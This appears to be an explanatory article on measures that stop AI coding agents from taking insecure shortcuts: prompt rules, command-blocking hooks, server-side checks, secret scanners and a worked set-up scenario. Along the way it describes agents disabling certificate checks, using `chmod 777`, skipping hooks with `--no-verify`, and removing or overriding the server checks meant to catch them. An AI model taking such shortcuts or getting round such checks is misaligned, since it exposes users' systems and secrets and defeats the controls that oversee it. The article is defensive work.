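The reminder lists mistakes that the researchers had already seen in these runs, including passwords in commands, `chmod 777`, unchecked downloads and disabled SSH host-key checks. It does not mention TLS certificates, which are covered only by a general instruction to disable security features cautiously and "only when strictly necessary". An agent that can't get past a certificate error might decide that disabling certificate checks is strictly necessary.

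Some agents have narrower rules. The prompt in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) forbids skipping hooks unless the user asks for it and lists `git commit --no-verify` as something to avoid. If a hook rejects a commit, the agent has to fix the problem and make a new commit. Rules can have side effects. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) found that agents passed 90.9 percent of hidden tests with a one-page rules file and 98.2 percent without it. One agent accounted for most of the difference. A filter outside the models blocked every forbidden request.

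### A security phrase or a scanner report in the question

Sajadi and colleagues tested similar additions to single questions. They chose 50 of their Stack Overflow questions for which none of the three models had given a warning. A Stack Overflow user had pointed out the weakness in 25 of them, and the researchers had rewritten the code in the other 25, where nobody had pointed it out.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the questions with the phrase "Address security vulnerabilities" at the end. It now gave a warning for 19 of the first 25 questions but only 6 of the second 25. The phrase was the best of several they tried, so it may work less well on other questions. The low result for the second group suggests that a general phrase helps little if the model doesn't detect the weakness.

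In a second test, the researchers replaced the general phrase with the CodeQL scanner's description of each weakness. GPT-4 then addressed the weakness in 24 of the first 25 questions and 20 of the second 25. In the other six, it answered the question but ignored the description.

In 4 of the 50 replies, GPT-4 dealt only with security. When one user asked how to stop a program from creating several database entries for the same person, the reply covered the insecure handling of login details but did not fix the duplicate entries. An agent that did the same would make the program safer without solving the original problem.

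This test favored the scanner, CodeQL, because the researchers had used it to choose the questions, so it had already found a weakness in every one. In ordinary use it misses many. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) cites a test in which CodeQL found 27 of 120 confirmed vulnerabilities in Java code. But CodeQL has a rule against `verify=False`, so this method is well suited to catching disabled certificate checks in Python.

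### Whether the more secure code still works

Counting only weaknesses can make a poor method look good, because a program that does nothing is hard to attack. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code and found that 102 had not measured whether the code still worked. Kadam was the review's only author and used language models to help select and read the studies.

Kadam then tested ten methods on current models. Many of these methods call the model several times, which would help even without a special technique, because you can keep the best answer. Kadam therefore compared each method with "best of four", which generates four programs, discards those that fail the task's example tests, and keeps the one with the fewest scanner findings.

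The table shows results for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. The scanner findings come from 470 programming requests from Stack Overflow. A program had to work and pass security tests to count in the next column. The last column uses programming contests held after the model was trained.

| Method | Programs with a scanner finding | Programs that work and are secure | Contest problems solved |
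|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 44.8% | 49.5% | 27.7% |
| Best of four | 35.6% | 55.4% | 29.1% |
| Instruction that names the goal, best of four | 44.4% | 58.9% | 28.1% |
| Secure examples in the prompt, best of four | 35.1% | 50.4% | 28.9% |
| Scanner feedback, up to four calls | 15.4% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 27.7% | 56.2% | 28.1% |

In each round of scanner feedback, the model received up to three findings, security findings first, and a revision was kept only if it passed the example tests and had fewer findings. This reduced the number of programs with a finding by about two thirds, and the effect was similar on the other three models. But scanner feedback was no better than best of four at producing programs that were both working and secure. The gap on Gemma was one percentage point, with a margin of error of about seven.

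A scanner looks for known bad patterns and can easily find `verify=False`, but it may miss code that is insecure because a protection is missing, such as a login check that an agent has emptied. Kadam describes a study in which models repeatedly revised code. When a scanner had to approve each revision, the rate of hidden security losses rose from 12.5 to 20.8 percent because the scanner's rules did not detect the removal of defensive code.

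The effect of security instructions varied by model. Mentioning security in the request raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure on Gemma, but the share fell from 75 to 67 percent on Claude Opus 5.5. Kadam's review found that security prompts often change which weaknesses appear rather than how many there are. In another study it covers, general security advice in the prompt often produced code that did not compile and still had the vulnerabilities.

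Training gave similar results to scanner feedback. Kadam used reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing tests with no scanner findings. The trained Gemma model had fewer findings but did not produce measurably more working and secure programs than best-of-four sampling. Some earlier security training methods did worse. In a re-test by Wu and colleagues, cited by Kadam, these methods often cut the rate of code that was both safe and correct by 14 to 54 percent.

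These remedies can make a model's code less likely to work, depending on the test. On HumanEval+, an older set of problems that models may have seen in training, scanner feedback lowered Gemma's pass rate from 96 to 86 percent. None of the methods made a measurable difference on the new contest problems. On large tasks in real repositories, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 75 percent without scanner feedback and 66 percent with it.

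Kadam also ran 29 published security methods on Gemma. Compared with the same kind of sampling without the method, 23 produced fewer scanner findings, but only 6 produced more programs that were both working and secure, and all 6 gains were within the margin of error. These results cover only writing secure programs, so they do not show whether an agent that has learned to avoid `verify=False` in code would also avoid `curl -k` in a terminal after a failed download.

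### Blocking an agent's commands

Users can have the software around the model block a command instead of asking the model to avoid it. Many coding agents support hooks, programs that the user sets to run at fixed points in the agent's loop. These are separate from Git's pre-commit hooks. *YUL* (2026) describes how a hook can inspect each command before it runs, then allow or block it. If the hook blocks the command, the model receives the hook's message in place of the command's output and can try again.

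*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists such hooks in OpenHands, Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf. An OpenHands hook can also stop the agent from declaring a task finished until the tests or the linter have run, and a Copilot hook can start a scan for secrets.

A hook that blocks insecure commands runs whether or not the model follows its instructions, but its author has to anticipate each form of the command. A hook that looks for `chmod 777` will not catch `chmod a+rwx`, which sets the same permissions. One that looks for `curl -k` will miss `--insecure`. It will also miss a Python script that the agent writes and then runs, unless it checks file edits too. Blocking every use of `-k` would stop the agent from inspecting a broken certificate when a person asks it to.

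The refusal message also matters, because "Command refused" alone leaves the agent with the same error and one fewer way around it. If the message includes the location of the company's certificate file, the agent has a secure way to continue. There do not seem to be any measurements of how often agents take the secure route after a refusal or how often they look for another shortcut.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to publishing code. In its example, a policy for Copilot chat in Microsoft's editor VS Code blocks `git push`, the command that sends commits to a shared server, until a security scan has passed. If the agent changes a file after the scan, it must scan again before pushing. The agent can still experiment locally, but a `chmod 777` on the machine takes effect immediately, before any push.

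### Checks on the server

A Git pre-commit hook is easier to bypass than a hook around the agent, because `--no-verify` skips it. But that option affects only Git on the programmer's machine, so the server handles the commit like any other.

A project can repeat the check on the server, where the hosting service runs the linter, tests or security scanner and blocks the pull request from merging into the main branch until they pass. An agent can still skip its local hook, but a `verify=False` in the code will fail the same rule on the server.

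This works only if the agent cannot change the check or merge code without passing it. The settings for these checks are often stored in the same repository as the code, so a pull request that adds `verify=False` could also remove the rule against it. A project can require a person to approve changes to those settings. It also has to deny the agent's account administrator rights, because some projects let administrators override a failed check.

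A server check also runs only after the push, so if an agent commits a password and pushes it, the check can block the merge, but the password is already on the server. GitHub's push protection scans commits as they arrive and blocks the push if it detects a secret.

Push protection has two forms, according to GitHub's *About push protection*. One protects a repository, and an administrator has to switch it on. The other protects a user's account and is on by default, but it covers only pushes to public repositories. Users can bypass either one. According to Help Net Security's *GitHub push protection now on by default for public repositories*, a user can remove the secret or declare it safe and push anyway. If only the account protection is on, nobody receives an alert about the bypass.

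GitHub reported in *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) that, by its own count, push protection had prevented 17,000 potential leaks in about a year. The number of real leaks prevented could be much lower, because some programmers would have noticed the secret before pushing and some of the blocked secrets may no longer have worked. Organisations can now see how many secrets push protection blocked and how many blocks their users bypassed, according to GitHub's *Enhanced push protection features for developers and organizations*. A company could use these figures to compare its agents with its programmers.

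### What secret scanners find and miss

A scanner finds a secret most easily if the secret has a fixed format. Many a service starts each of its keys with the same few letters, followed by a set number of characters. In February 2024, GitHub's scanner covered more than 200 token types and patterns from over 180 providers, according to *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). A made-up password has no such format. For example, `benchmark_pass`, which an agent typed into a database command in the set-up tasks, looks like an ordinary variable name.

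*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023) ran nine scanners on 818 repositories with known secrets. The table shows three of the scanners. Every row except the last gives the share of distinct secrets that the scanner found anywhere in the repository.

| | Gitleaks | TruffleHog | GitHub's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private keys | 99% | 59% | 33% |
| API keys and secrets | 75% | 33% | 38% |
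| Database and server addresses | 41% | 98% | 67% |
| Passwords | 85% | 17% | 23% |
| All secrets | 88% | 52% | 36% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 46% | 6% | 75% |

None of the nine scanners found most of the secrets without also raising many false alarms. Gitleaks found the most, but more than half of its alerts were wrong. GitHub's scanner raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly two thirds of the secrets. Accepting more missed secrets to reduce false alarms is reasonable for a tool that interrupts people's work, because people will learn to bypass a block that is usually wrong. But with so many secrets missed, a successful push is weak evidence that the code contains no passwords.

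The scanners have changed since 2023, and results depend on what else is in the file. In *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026), TruffleHog found none of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) access keys when each was alone in a file, and all of them when the file also contained the matching secret key. Testing only single keys or only realistic pairs would therefore give a misleading picture of how well the tool detects AWS keys.

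Scanners of this kind read saved files, so they miss anything an agent only types in a terminal. Server checks therefore cannot replace a hook that inspects the agent's commands, though they also cover code written by people and other tools.

### Removing the cause of the error

An administrator can often prevent the error before the agent starts, so that the secure route is also the shortest one. They can install the company's certificate authority on the machine, point `REQUESTS_CA_BUNDLE` to it, and give directories the right owner and group. They can also set up a secret store, a service that keeps passwords encrypted and releases them only to approved programs, to supply the password when the program runs.

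The experiment by Jha and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that preparing the machine would help, since agents rarely behaved unsafely when no error blocked them. But most of the unsafe behaviour did not involve insecure shortcuts, and nobody had prepared those machines in the way described here. Preparation would also not stop an agent from setting a directory's permissions to 777 as a precaution.

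The closest direct test, by Shen and colleagues, involved only people. Participants still got the error, but they chose far fewer insecure fixes when a tool listed narrower ones. The experiment would be fairly easy to repeat with agents, since they could read the same list. The result may differ, because an agent may already know the narrow fix but choose the broad one to save steps.

Another idea is to show a safer alternative beside an insecure answer. This would give programmers something secure to paste, which the warnings in Stack Overflow comments don't.

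The nearest test with models is in Kadam's comparison, where one method put passages from a style guide and examples of secure code in the prompt. It did no better than best of four on the security measures for any of the four models. The examples may have helped so little because they were general, rather than replacements for a particular insecure answer. Another study in the review found that raw examples of secure code did not significantly help, but that short guidelines drawn from such examples worked better. A collection of examples can also do harm. In one attack that Kadam describes, a single malicious example compromised up to 48 percent of the generated code.

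### A set-up task with both errors

Suppose a company asks an agent to install a script that downloads order data from a supplier every night. The script runs under an account called `collector` and saves the data in `/srv/orders`. A web server running under its own account reads the files to display a report. The machine is behind the company's proxy, and the script needs a secret token to log in to the supplier.

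When the first run stops with `CERTIFICATE_VERIFY_FAILED`, the agent may add `verify=False`. If an administrator had installed the company's certificate authority and pointed Requests to it, the download would have worked and the agent would have had no reason to change anything.

The reminder that Kozak and colleagues tested would give only general guidance here, because it does not mention certificate checks. A hook that inspects edits can refuse the change and return the path to the company's certificate file. The agent then writes `verify="/etc/ssl/company-ca.pem"` and runs the script again. Without a hook, a scanner can report the line afterwards, and a required check on the server can keep it out of the main branch. But by then the agent has probably tested the script and sent the real token over a connection that accepted any certificate. If it used `curl -k` for that test, the server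 check will not detect that command.

The download now works, but the script fails with `Permission denied` because `/srv/orders` belongs to the administrator. The shortcut is `sudo chmod 777 /srv/orders`. The reminder is more likely to work this time because it names the command. A hook can also block the command and suggest the narrower fix of making `collector` the directory's owner, assigning the directory to a group that includes the web server's account, and setting its mode to 2750.

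With this mode, only `collector` can add or remove files, the group can read the directory, and no one else has access. The leading 2 gives new files the directory's group. An administrator who had set this up in advance would have prevented the error. Permissions on this machine are not part of the repository, so a server check can help only if the agent also saved the `chmod` command in an installation script.

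Committing the script still exposes the token if the agent has typed it into the code. GitHub's push protection will block the push only if it recognises the format of the supplier's tokens, and it probably doesn't recognise a small supplier's. A secret store avoids the problem by passing the token to the script when it runs at night, so the agent never has to put the token in the code.
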